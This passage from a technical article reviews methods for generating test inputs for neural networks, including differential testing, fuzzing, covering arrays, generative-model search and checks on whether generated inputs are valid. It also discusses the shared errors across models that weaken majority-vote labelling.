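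The size of the gain is puzzling. These networks started with between 98.33% and 98.96% accuracy on the ordinary test set, so they could improve by at most 1.67 points. They could lead by 3 points there only if the networks in the comparison groups had become worse. An improvement in three small digit-recognition networks is also weak evidence about large networks, for which 100 extra images are a much smaller share of the training data.

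Inputs on which networks disagree can also help find mislabelled training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated digits that the clean network read as 9 and the corrupted one read as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to those digits. This correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The method depends on having a clean network for comparison, and someone with clean data may have easier ways to find bad labels.

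### Errors that all the networks share

If every network gives the same wrong answer, DeepXplore detects no disagreement and doesn't save the input. Labeling inputs by majority vote makes this worse, because when most of the networks are wrong, retraining teaches their mistake to the rest. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it minor in practice. They argue that most networks are built and trained independently, so "the odds of all of them making the same mistake is low".

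The networks that DeepXplore compares are only weakly independent. The three digit classifiers belong to one family and were trained on the same 60,000 images. The three steering networks are variants of one Nvidia design and were trained on the same driving footage.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe earlier proposals to test safety-critical software by running two separately written versions and accepting the output whenever they agreed. This assumes that the versions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification, without discussing the work, for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In 1984 each program was run on a million random tests, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9%. Yet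 programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight of the 27 failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because some parts of a problem are harder than others and people tend to make mistakes in the same places.

How much this matters for differential testing follows from a formula in a paper co-written by Suman Jana, one of DeepXplore's authors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two systems that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

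p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two systems have the same error rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then disagreement between them exposes a fraction (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of each system's errors. For two systems that are each wrong 2% of the time, that is 98% if their errors are independent, but only 29% if ρ is 0.7. Making both systems more accurate barely changes these figures, because 1 − p is already close to 1 and the fraction depends almost entirely on ρ.

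The errors of different image classifiers are highly correlated. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained thirteen networks that differed in features such as design, training procedure or random starting values. On average, the networks misclassified about 31% of the 50,000 photographs in a standard test set. All thirteen misclassified the same 14.3%, about 7,000 photographs, which is nearly half of an average network's errors. If all the photographs were equally difficult and the errors independent, practically none would be misclassified by all thirteen. The consistency of errors between two networks was about 0.7, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect overlap. Eleven networks of radically different kinds showed the same pattern.

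Two networks that are both wrong about a photograph may still give different wrong answers, and differential testing would catch that. When Meding and colleagues removed the photographs that nearly every network got right or nearly every network got wrong, the remaining errors of some pairs of networks looked almost independent. So comparing networks can work well on inputs of middling difficulty, but their agreement is the weakest evidence that they are right on the hardest inputs.

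Many language models have taken the same multiple-choice tests, so we can check how often they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, mostly with nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. This suggests that the problem of shared mistakes grows as systems improve, which weakens the reply that such mistakes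 are unlikely.

Choosing models from different makers may do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested fifteen language models from five families, using a simple classifier trained on activations to determine whether each model accepted a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Overall, disagreement between models exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

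Adding more systems helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was right on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29. Kohli calculates that the nine models provide about as much information as two independent voters.

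A majority vote is also an unreliable source of labels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the correct answer because models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

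These results come from language models, whose training data may overlap more than that of two steering networks, so the exact figures don't transfer to DeepXplore's networks. But together with the evidence from image classifiers, they show that the 2017 reply doesn't hold as a general claim. The weakness is also a problem for corner cases. If several networks learned from footage without snow, none of them is prepared for it, and comparing them will reveal the problem only if they fail in different ways, which isn't guaranteed.

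Disagreement between models is still useful evidence of an error. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used a second language model to measure how improbable the first model's answer was. On a broad knowledge test, this measure ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. It worked about as well when the second model was no more capable than the first, so testers can find some errors without a better model. The method misses errors that both models make with confidence.

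## Other ways to generate test inputs: transformations, guided search, generative models and simulators

DeepXplore needs several networks to compare and gradients to guide its search. Other generators can test a single network, and many never calculate a gradient. They differ mostly in what they alter, which largely determines the failures they can find. Some alter the pixels of a photograph, while others alter a description of the input, the latent code from which a generative model produces it, or a simulated road.

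### Transforming real photographs

DeepXplore could not add rain to an image, but *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which has two authors in common with it, can. DeepTest changes photographs from a car's camera in nine ways. It can change the brightness, as DeepXplore did, or the contrast, by multiplying every pixel by a constant. It can shift, scale, slant or rotate the picture to imitate a different camera position. It can also add blur, fog or rain, using stacked Photoshop filters for the fog and rain.

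DeepTest also applies two of these changes together to a photograph, at random settings, and checks whether the result activates any neuron that no earlier test has activated. If so, it saves the new image as a test, adds it to the images it will change further, and gives those two changes priority in later attempts. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it moves on to the next image. This search is greedy, meaning that it takes every immediate gain and never goes back to look for a better combination.

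Tian and colleagues tried this on three steering networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition. For the image-processing part of one network, 100 photographs gave a neuron coverage of 46%. Adding 7,000 variants with one change each raised it to 75%, while the greedy search reached 88% with only 254 images. This doesn't show that the guidance helped, because the 254 images had at least two changes each. Random pairs of changes might have done as well.

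DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, and Tian and colleagues judged 130 of them to be false alarms after looking through them. One network produced 4,112 of the errors in fog and another produced 650 in rain, so three quarters of the total may come from two failure modes.

A transformation keeps the scene the camera recorded, so it cannot add a pedestrian or make a bus pull out. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their list of changes is not exhaustive. They add that real rain may look different from their synthetic rain, because its appearance depends on factors such as the position of the sun and the size of the drops.

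### Fuzzing: keeping whatever looks new

Programmers have long found bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on many randomly altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps any altered input that runs code no earlier input ran, and alters it further. DeepTest's search resembles this method. TensorFuzz, the tool that found the undefined arithmetic described earlier, is a coverage-guided fuzzer that alters inputs with random noise.

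TensorFuzz counts an image as new if its activations in a chosen layer, often the last or second-to-last, are far enough from those of the images it has kept. If the required distance is near zero, almost every image counts as new and the rule doesn't guide the search. TensorFuzz alters recently kept images more often than older ones, since the recent ones are more likely to lead to something new.

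Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz, their guided search, with random changes. TensorFuzz found the arithmetic error in all ten runs, while random changes never found it in ten runs of 100,000 attempts each. They also converted a digit classifier from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a common way to fit a network onto a phone. The two versions gave the same answers on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz found inputs on which their answers differed near 70% of the seed images it tried, and the same number of random changes found none.

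The tool could change each pixel by up to 0.4, a large change if brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does. Odena and Goodfellow argue that nearly all images within this range still clearly show one digit. Reducing the precision of the network's numbers changes its scores only slightly, so the disagreements probably occur on images where the scores for two digits are almost tied. An ordinary test set has few such images.

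Repeated changes can make an image unrecognizable, so *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) limits them. It may shift, scale, slant or rotate an image only once. It may change brightness, contrast, blur and noise repeatedly, as long as either only a small share of the pixels has changed, by any amount, or every pixel has changed by less than a set share of the brightness range. It makes more attempts on images that are further from these pixel limits.

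Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on seven networks, guided by each of six coverage measures in turn, for 24 hours per run. Most runs found thousands of failing images, but one, which used neuron coverage to test a photograph classifier called ResNet-20, found none. After 24 batches, no image raised the coverage any further, so the tool kept altering the same images by one small step each, which was not enough to cause an error. With the other five measures, it found between 6,100 and 7,900 failures on the same network.

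An engineer who saw only the run with neuron coverage might have concluded that ResNet-20 was robust. A fuzzer can miss a failure because the rules on allowed changes exclude it, or because the intermediate inputs that lead to it don't count as new.

### Filling a map of input types

An engineer with eight thousand failing images still doesn't know what kind of image fails. To help with this, the tool DeepHyperion sorts inputs by features that people can understand. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) tested it on digits and simulated driving.

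The tool first converts each digit into a set of smooth curves with a few control points. Moving a point bends the stroke slightly, so the result still looks handwritten. The tool then places the digit on a grid, for example with boldness (the number of light pixels) on one axis and rotation on the other. Each cell holds the digit closest to failing, measured by the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one. This value is negative when the network misreads the digit.

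The search picks a filled cell at random, alters its digit and works out which cell the new digit belongs to. The new digit goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if the new digit is closer to failing than the one already there. This method comes from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015). The search spreads across the map because it picks cells at random rather than concentrating on the worst failures.

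Zohdinasab and colleagues gave the tool an hour to test a digit reader with 99.8% accuracy, starting from pictures of 5s. When it mapped the digits by boldness and rotation, it produced an average of 7,292 misread digits per run. Two rival tools produced 43 and 111. Many of the misread digits are probably near-copies of each other, so the map is more useful than the total. It shows that thin, left-leaning 5s are very likely to be misread. Another map shows that bold 5s are misread when part of the stroke closes into a circle and looks like a 6 or a 9. Some of those may have become 6s, in which case the network read them correctly.

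To choose the map's axes, three of the researchers looked through MNIST images and named four features: boldness, discontinuity, rotation and smoothness. They often disagreed about smoothness, and the best formula they found for it had a correlation of only 0.05 with their ratings, so they left it out. As a result, no axis on the map will show whether the network has trouble with jagged digits.

### Covering combinations of factors

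DeepHyperion's experiments used two features at a time, but a corner case may need several conditions at once. Ten factors with three values each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At five minutes per test, running them all in a driving simulator would take 205 days.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few factors instead of every combination of all of them. For example, nine tests are enough to include every pair of values for four factors, which have 81 combinations in total:

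| Test | Weather | Light | Traffic | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | None | Straight |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Light | Junction |
| 3 | Clear | Night | Heavy | Curve |
| 4 | Rain | Day | Light | Curve |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Heavy | Straight |
| 6 | Rain | Night | None | Junction |
| 7 | Fog | Day | Heavy | Junction |
| 8 | Fog | Dusk | None | Curve |
| 9 | Fog | Night | Light | Straight |

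Any two columns contain all nine pairs of their values, but no row combines rain, a curve and heavy traffic, which are three of the four conditions in the corner case described at the start. A tester has to cover triples or larger groups of values to be sure of including such a case.

Mathematicians call such a test set a covering array. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, constructed one with 45 tests that covers every combination of values for any three of twelve three-valued factors. If these tests are divided into three groups by the value of one factor, the smallest group has at most 15 tests. That group must include every pair of values of the other eleven factors, because the full set includes every triple. So 15 tests are enough to cover every pair for eleven factors, and therefore for ten.

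| What the tests must include, for ten three-valued factors | Number of tests that is enough | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 15 | 1¼ hours |
| Every triple | 45 | 3¾ hours |
| Every group of four | 183 | 15 hours |
| Every combination | 59,049 | 205 days |

These sets may not be the smallest possible. For pairs, Colbourn and colleagues showed that 12 tests are too few even for eight factors, so the minimum for ten is 13, 14 or 15. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the minimum is generally unknown except for pairs of two-valued factors.

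Testing small combinations of inputs works if most failures need only a few factors to coincide. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. This is good evidence for ordinary programs, where a branch usually depends on a few conditions. But a neural network adds up weighted contributions from all its inputs, so many small influences could combine to cause a failure. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image networks under combined disturbances, describes the method's reliance on small combinations as an assumption.

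*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must choose a finite set of values for a continuous factor, such as fog density. Tests with only no fog, light fog and dense fog will miss a failure that occurs only at some density in between. Sim-ATAV, the tool in the 2019 driving work, therefore uses a covering array for discrete factors and a search for continuous ones.

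### Searching the latent space of a generative model

A generative model learns from many example images how to generate new ones. There are three common kinds. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. A variational autoencoder trains one network to compress an image into a short list of numbers and another to rebuild the image from those numbers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

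A generative model produces each image from a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. Instead of changing pixels, a tester can search this space by choosing a code, generating the image, running the network under test on it, then adjusting the code and repeating. A small change to the code may alter the slant of a digit or the shape of a sleeve, which would take hundreds of coordinated pixel changes. Generative models can also alter existing photographs. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepRoad, which used a GAN to turn road photographs into snowy and rainy scenes because its developers considered DeepTest's filters too simple for complex weather.

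A model that draws freely also draws rubbish. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a common remedy, truncation, which moves each code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 1 the images are unchanged, and as ψ approaches 0 they all approach the same average image. The experiments tested classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), using a GAN that generates an image of a requested class.

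One search starts with the code for a 4, for example, and looks for the smallest amount of a rival answer's code, such as that for a 9, that changes the classifier's answer when mixed in. The other search only lowers ψ step by step until the answer changes. For each setting, two people looked at 25 images that had changed the classifier's answer and judged whether they still showed the original class.

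| Search | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 valid, 504 codes | 23 valid, 431 codes | 13 valid, 275 codes |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 valid, 455 codes | 24 valid, 392 codes | 17 valid, 158 codes |
| Mixing, ψ adapted to each code | 15 valid, 161 codes | 22 valid, 169 codes | 13 valid, 255 codes |
| Lowering ψ only | 19 valid, 499 codes | 25 valid, 93 codes | 16 valid, 266 codes |

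Each cell gives the number of valid images out of 25 and the number of starting codes the search used. Without truncation, more than half of the apparent failures on digits were invalid. No search was best on every dataset. Lowering ψ needed by far the fewest codes per valid failure on clothing, but on digits it needed more than twice as many as mixing with an adapted ψ. With only 25 images per setting, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

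Truncation keeps images recognisable by pulling them all towards the most typical one, which is a drawback for a tester looking for rare inputs. Merabishvili and colleagues measured variety as the average difference between the valid images, as measured by a separate image network. With mixing, a ψ of 0.6 lowered variety by 22% on digits, 31% on clothing and 10% on colour photographs.

### Four generators on the same networks

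Published results for different generators are hard to compare because each tool's developers choose their own networks and measures. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) ran four tools on the same three networks, with 1,000 correctly classified seed images for each.

DeepHunter is the fuzzer described above. DeepFault looks for neurons associated with wrong answers and alters images to activate them. AdvGAN trains a GAN to generate a small change that makes the network misclassify a given image. SinVAD searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder for test inputs.

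Each cell in the table gives the results for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), in that order.

| Tool | Seeds that led to a failure | Visible difference from the seed | Spread in the size of changes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71%; 72%; 34% | 0.45; 0.23; 0.22 | 0.64; 1.81; 4.56 | 2; 46; 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1%; 90%; 43% | 0.17; 0.61; 0.44 | 0.02; 0.51; 0.30 | 0.2; 1; 743 |
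| AdvGAN | 99%; 84%; 32% | 0.12; 0.29; 0.30 | 0.52; 0.72; 0.10 | 16; 25; 60 |
| SinVAD | 89%; 52%; 100% | 0.29; 0.56; 0.94 | 1.45; 4.93; 0 | 58; 87; 540 |

SinVAD's 100% is the worst result in the table because its autoencoder failed on ImageNet and produced invalid images, some of them just black, and the classifier's errors on these were counted as failures. The high visible difference (0.94) and the zero spread are signs of this, but ranking by failure count alone would have put SinVAD first.

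Apart from that, the ranking depends on the images. DeepFault was nearly useless on MNIST digits but was the most successful tool on CIFAR-10. On large photographs, AdvGAN is fast because, once trained, it produces a change in a single pass, while DeepHunter takes 18 minutes per image. Much of this research relies on MNIST, but a tool's results there are therefore a poor guide to its results on anything larger.

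Mzoughi and colleagues measured variety by the spread in the size of changes, which has much the same weakness as DeepXplore's measure. A tool that altered a hundred images in a hundred different ways, but always by the same amount, would score zero. The networks are also old designs, and neither this study nor the one on truncation tested a diffusion model.

### Simulated roads

All of these image tests check the network's outputs on individual images. In a driving simulator, the network's output controls the car, which changes the next image, so a small steering error can grow or be corrected. A failure in the simulator is an event, such as the car leaving its lane.

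To search for such events, a tester has to describe a scenario with numbers. In their driving experiments, Zohdinasab and colleagues described each road by ten points, 25 metres apart, with a smooth curve through them. DeepHyperion moved the points and rejected any road that crossed itself or left a fixed square. A steering network of Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, trained on 30 simulated roads, then drove along each accepted road. The score was the smallest distance between the car's centre and the edge of its lane during the drive, counted as negative once the centre had crossed the edge.

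In ten hours the tool found between 140 and 213 failures on average, depending on the map it was filling, while a rival tool found about five. The maps were less informative than those for digits. One shows, predictably, that the car is likely to leave its lane on roads where it drives close to the edge and keeps changing its steering angle. The map based only on the shape of the road, whose axes were the number of turns and the sharpest turn, had no area where failure was very likely.

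The simulated world also contained only a two-lane road across green grass on a clear day. DeepHyperion could not have found a failure in fog, however long it ran, because none of the numbers it changed represented fog.

Newer simulators generate the view with a learned model instead of drawing it from hand-built objects. GAIA-2, described in a 2025 paper by the British self-driving company Wayve, uses a diffusion model to produce matching video for several cameras. A user can specify the car's own movement, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout. The model fills in the rest using what it learned from recorded driving in Britain, the United States and Germany. This adds realistic detail and makes it much easier to request a rare situation, such as a dangerous manoeuvre by another car. However, the rarer the situation was in the recordings, the less certain it is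 that the model will get it right.

### What "systematic" can mean

These generators are systematic in that each follows a rule for choosing tests, and some also have a definite stopping point, such as when every pair of values has occurred or the map has no cells left to fill. But the rule applies only to a list of factors that a person wrote or a model learned.

Adding factors to the list requires surprisingly few extra tests. In the tables of Colbourn and colleagues, covering every triple takes 42 tests for eight three-valued factors and 57 for fifteen, although the number of possible combinations grows 2,187-fold. Thinking of the factors is harder, and a search cannot make up for a missing one. Mouret and Clune name this as a drawback of their own method, which cannot add kinds of cells that were not in the original map.

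In the case of the Tesla that hit a white trailer, DeepTest could have brightened the picture, but only if someone had already photographed such a trailer. The simulated roads in DeepHyperion's experiments had no trailers. A test set covering every triple of factor values would have included that combination of trailer colour, trailer height and sky brightness in 45 tests or fewer, provided that someone had listed those three among up to twelve factors.

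A generative model might have produced the scene without anyone listing those factors, if its training data contained enough such trailers. But its latent code has no entry labelled "trailer height", so a tester could not tell whether the codes already searched included that case.

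## Whether a generated input is valid and what the right answer is

Testers who count failures on generated inputs usually assume that each input still belongs to the task and that they know the right answer to it. If the generator produces a meaningless smudge, a network that labels it as a digit has not misread a digit. If the generator alters a picture of a 4 until it shows a 9, the network is correct to answer 9, even if the tester still expects a 4. Mzoughi and colleagues criticize many studies for counting failing inputs without examining their quality closely enough.

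### A 4 that stops being a 4

Suppose a generator starts from a clear handwritten 4, closes the gap at the top a little more at each step, and finally adds heavy noise. A tester shows each version to ten people. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Version | What ten people see | Network's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten see a 4 | 4 | Correct |
| B | Ten see a 4 | 9 | Failure |
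| C | Five see a 4, five see a 9 | 9 | No agreed right answer |
| D | Ten see a 9 | 9 | Correct |
| E | Ten see no digit | 8 | Invalid input |

A generator that compares every answer with the label of its seed would report four failures here, and only version B is clearly one.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Version D is valid by this definition, but its label differs from its seed's. An input can also be valid without being realistic. For example, a digitally altered dog can look very fake and still be recognisable as an animal.

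Ordinary programs often check their own inputs. A square-root function, for example, can report an error when it receives a negative number. A network that classifies animals will accept a picture of a car and name an animal, so testers have to check separately that a generated input is valid.

### Scoring resemblance to real data

One automatic check uses a variational autoencoder, which is trained on the same images as the network under test and learns to compress them and rebuild them well. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unlike the training data.

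*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) used a version that outputs two numbers per pixel, an expected brightness and a spread. The score is the probability of the actual image, calculated from these numbers. If a corner pixel has an expected brightness of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05, an actual brightness of 0.9 lowers the score drastically.

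The tester then needs a threshold. Dola and colleagues scored equally sized images of real digits and clothing, and chose the threshold that best separated them. This threshold misclassified fewer than 2% of the images in each set, but telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than deciding whether a damaged 4 is still a digit.

They applied the check to DeepXplore and two other generators: DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to a seed, and DeepConcolic, which combines test runs with symbolic reasoning about the network. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid by this measure, but the share depended heavily on the kind of change. For digits, more than 90% of the images DeepXplore made with rectangles were invalid, compared with less than 1% of those it made with small patches. All of DeepConcolic's images failed the check.

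Invalid inputs also distort coverage. In an ordinary program, they mostly exercise the code that checks inputs and reports errors. A network has no separate part for this, so a meaningless image can activate many of the same neurons as a digit, and some others. On LeNet-1, 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons. Adding 100 invalid ones raised the total to 42, and neuron coverage from 69% to 81%, without testing digit recognition any further.

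Dola and colleagues report that invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of their comparisons. This somewhat overstates the effect, because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid images to compare. Among the rest, the share is just under 60%, which is still enough to show that a tester who rewards coverage may be rewarding invalid images.

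They also added the score to DeepXplore's objective, so the search would favour images resembling real ones. From 200 seeds on each of four digit networks, the modified search produced 191 images that passed the check, compared with 36 for the original.

Whether a generated input passes depends on which generative model checks it. PixelCNN++, a model that calculates an image's probability directly, rejected every digit from DLFuzz. The autoencoder rejected between 36% and 46% of the digits generated for three networks and under 1% of those for the fourth.

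### Where people disagree with the filter

Riccio and Tonella compared automatic validity checks with human judgement. They ran five generators on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and larger photographs, and had 220 people judge whether the resulting images were valid, with two people judging each image. They dropped images on which the two judges disagreed. They tested two automatic checks, one of which was developed by Dola and colleagues. The other, SelfOracle, also uses an autoencoder but sets its threshold from ordinary data alone. Riccio and Tonella tuned it to reject only one ordinary image in 10,000.

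The filters agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but some results were much worse. For DeepXplore's digits, the judges agreed on 93 images, and the filter of Dola and colleagues matched their verdict on only 10. It accepted 28 images, 18 of which people rejected, and it rejected the other 65, all of which people accepted. The likely reason is that MNIST digits have a black background, which DeepXplore's changes often turn partly grey. People hardly care about this, but it differs from the images the autoencoder was trained on.

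The filters made the opposite error with larger photographs. Both accepted every image from SINVAD, the latent-space generator, but people accepted only 60% of the images on which they agreed with one another. Some images combined familiar textures into objects that made no sense.

A filter that scores inputs by their resemblance to the training data gives its lowest scores to situations missing from that data, which are the ones a tester looking for corner cases wants to find. For DeepXplore's digits, the stricter filter would have rejected 65 of 75 recognisable images, and the more lenient SelfOracle would have rejected 60. But without a filter, the tester has to look through every generated image, including the unrecognisable ones.

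Truncation, described earlier, involves the same trade-off between recognisable and varied images. Merabishvili and colleagues found that truncating too strongly, by lowering ψ from 0.6 to 0.5, made digits both less varied and less often recognisable. Adapting ψ to each code did better, producing valid digits that were 30% more varied than without truncation. This suggests the trade-off does not always hold, although the 30% figure comes from only 15 valid images.

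### Valid images with the wrong label

A filter can't detect version D in the example, because a good 9 resembles the training data. Riccio and Tonella found that valid generated images often no longer show the seed's digit. People considered 90% of SINVAD's house numbers valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the seed's digit, so about 8% of its apparent failures were confirmed misreadings. Across all five generators, 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. On handwritten digits, DLFuzz's small pixel changes kept the label 99% of the time, compared with 58% for SINVAD.

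Newer generative models produce better images, which are more likely to be valid but may not keep their intended label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model, and had 364 people judge the results. Each cell below gives the number of images that changed the classifier's answer, how many of those were valid, and how many of the valid ones kept their label. The figures are for the larger of two step sizes.

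| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| Small colour photographs | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

The diffusion model was the worst choice for both kinds of digits and clearly the best for photographs. It had been trained on colour pictures, and a short retraining on grey digits may not have been enough. Even among its teddy bear images, nearly all of which were valid, 36 of 82 no longer showed a teddy bear.

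*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that controls the diffusion model more closely. HyNeA generates an image, then trains a small additional network for that image until the classifier's answer changes, while the original diffusion model stays fixed. In a survey on ten classes of photographs, people found the intended object in 79% of cases, compared with 46% for an earlier diffusion method and 29% for a GAN.

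This looks like progress, but the survey was small. Twenty people gave usable answers, each saw one of two batches, and their agreement was only fair (0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The figure for the earlier diffusion method comes from just four images. If 79% is about right, about a fifth of HyNeA's reported failures would still be doubtful.

### Rules that replace the right answer

Sometimes a tester can check an answer without knowing what it should be, by using a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the answer may change when the input changes in a known way. For example, if swapping two long numbers changes the result of an adding program, the tester can tell that the program is faulty without knowing the correct sum. For a steering network, a natural relation is that light rain should not change the steering angle.

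Demanding exactly the same angle would produce endless false alarms, since a bend has more than one safe angle. DeepTest, the tool that adds rain and fog to road photographs, therefore allows some error. It accepts the network's answer if

(s − t)² ≤ λE,

where s is the angle that a human driver chose for the original photograph, t is the network's angle for the changed one, and E is the network's average squared error on the originals. The tester chooses the multiple λ. DeepTest measures angles on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees.

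One of the networks that Tian and colleagues tested had an E of 0.06, so DeepTest's limit on its squared error is 0.06λ. Suppose the human drove straight ahead and the network steers 10 degrees to one side when rain is added to the image. The squared error is (10/25)² = 0.16. DeepTest reports an error at λ = 2, where the limit is 0.12, but not at λ = 5, where the limit is 0.30. Now suppose the network is 7 degrees off on a bend where either angle would be safe. The squared error is about 0.08, so DeepTest raises a false alarm at λ = 1, where the limit is 0.06, but not at λ = 2.

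The table shows the effect on the number of errors reported for three networks together. The second column is calculated from E = 0.06.

| λ | Largest error allowed | Errors in rain | Errors in fog | Errors after simple changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 degrees | 6,133 | 9,018 | 23,391 |
| 2 | 8.7 degrees | 2,650 | 6,503 | 6,778 |
| 5 | 13.7 degrees | 741 | 4,448 | 330 |
| 10 | 19.4 degrees | 63 | 2,801 | 3 |

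At λ = 5, the setting used for their main results, Tian and colleagues judged 8% of the errors after simple changes to be false alarms, along with 3% of those in rain and under 1% of those in fog. They checked only errors the tool had reported, so nobody knows how many of the 5,392 rain errors that disappear between λ = 1 and λ = 5 were real. A limit of nearly 14 degrees is generous, so I expect a fair number of them were real.

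The rule also gives worse networks a more lenient test, because E is the network's own average error. Another of the three networks had an E of 0.10, so at λ = 5 it could be 17.7 degrees off and still pass.

For simple changes such as rotation, DeepTest has an additional filter that drops a change altogether if the network's average error is much higher on the changed photographs than on the originals, because the correct steering angle may have changed too. This makes sense for a photograph rotated by 30 degrees. But if a network steers badly whenever the camera is slightly tilted, the filter can remove the evidence of that failure. At λ = 5, the number of errors after simple changes ranges from 95 to 641, depending on how strictly the tester sets the filter.

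### People, votes and model judges

When no relation applies, someone or something has to label the generated input. Human labels are the usual standard, since the task is normally to see what people see, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and people don't always agree. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, two judges agreed on whether a handwritten digit was valid at least 93% of the time, but for house numbers they agreed only 68% to 76% of the time. Dropping the disputed images makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many borderline images, where a network's mistakes are hardest to judge.

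Labelling inputs by a majority vote of networks is easy, but the vote is least reliable on hard inputs because networks share errors. It also assigns a label to invalid inputs, such as meaningless smudges, unless the networks have a "none of these" option.

A language model can also be given the option of calling an input invalid. *XMutant* (2025) describes a generator that alters film reviews, among other inputs, and uses ChatGPT to label each review "positive", "negative" or "invalid". Because ChatGPT's answers vary, the procedure asks five times per review and averages the results. This reduces random variation but does not correct a consistent misunderstanding. For images, the same work uses SelfOracle and human judges. It is sensible to let a model sort most of the inputs and have people check a random sample of both those it accepted and those it rejected. Checking only the accepted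 inputs would miss valid ones that were wrongly rejected, such as the 65 readable digits the filter discarded.

### From the simulator to the road

In a driving simulator, the right answer is often easy to state. The car must stay in its lane and not hit anybody. But when the simulated car fails, a real car might not fail in the same situation.

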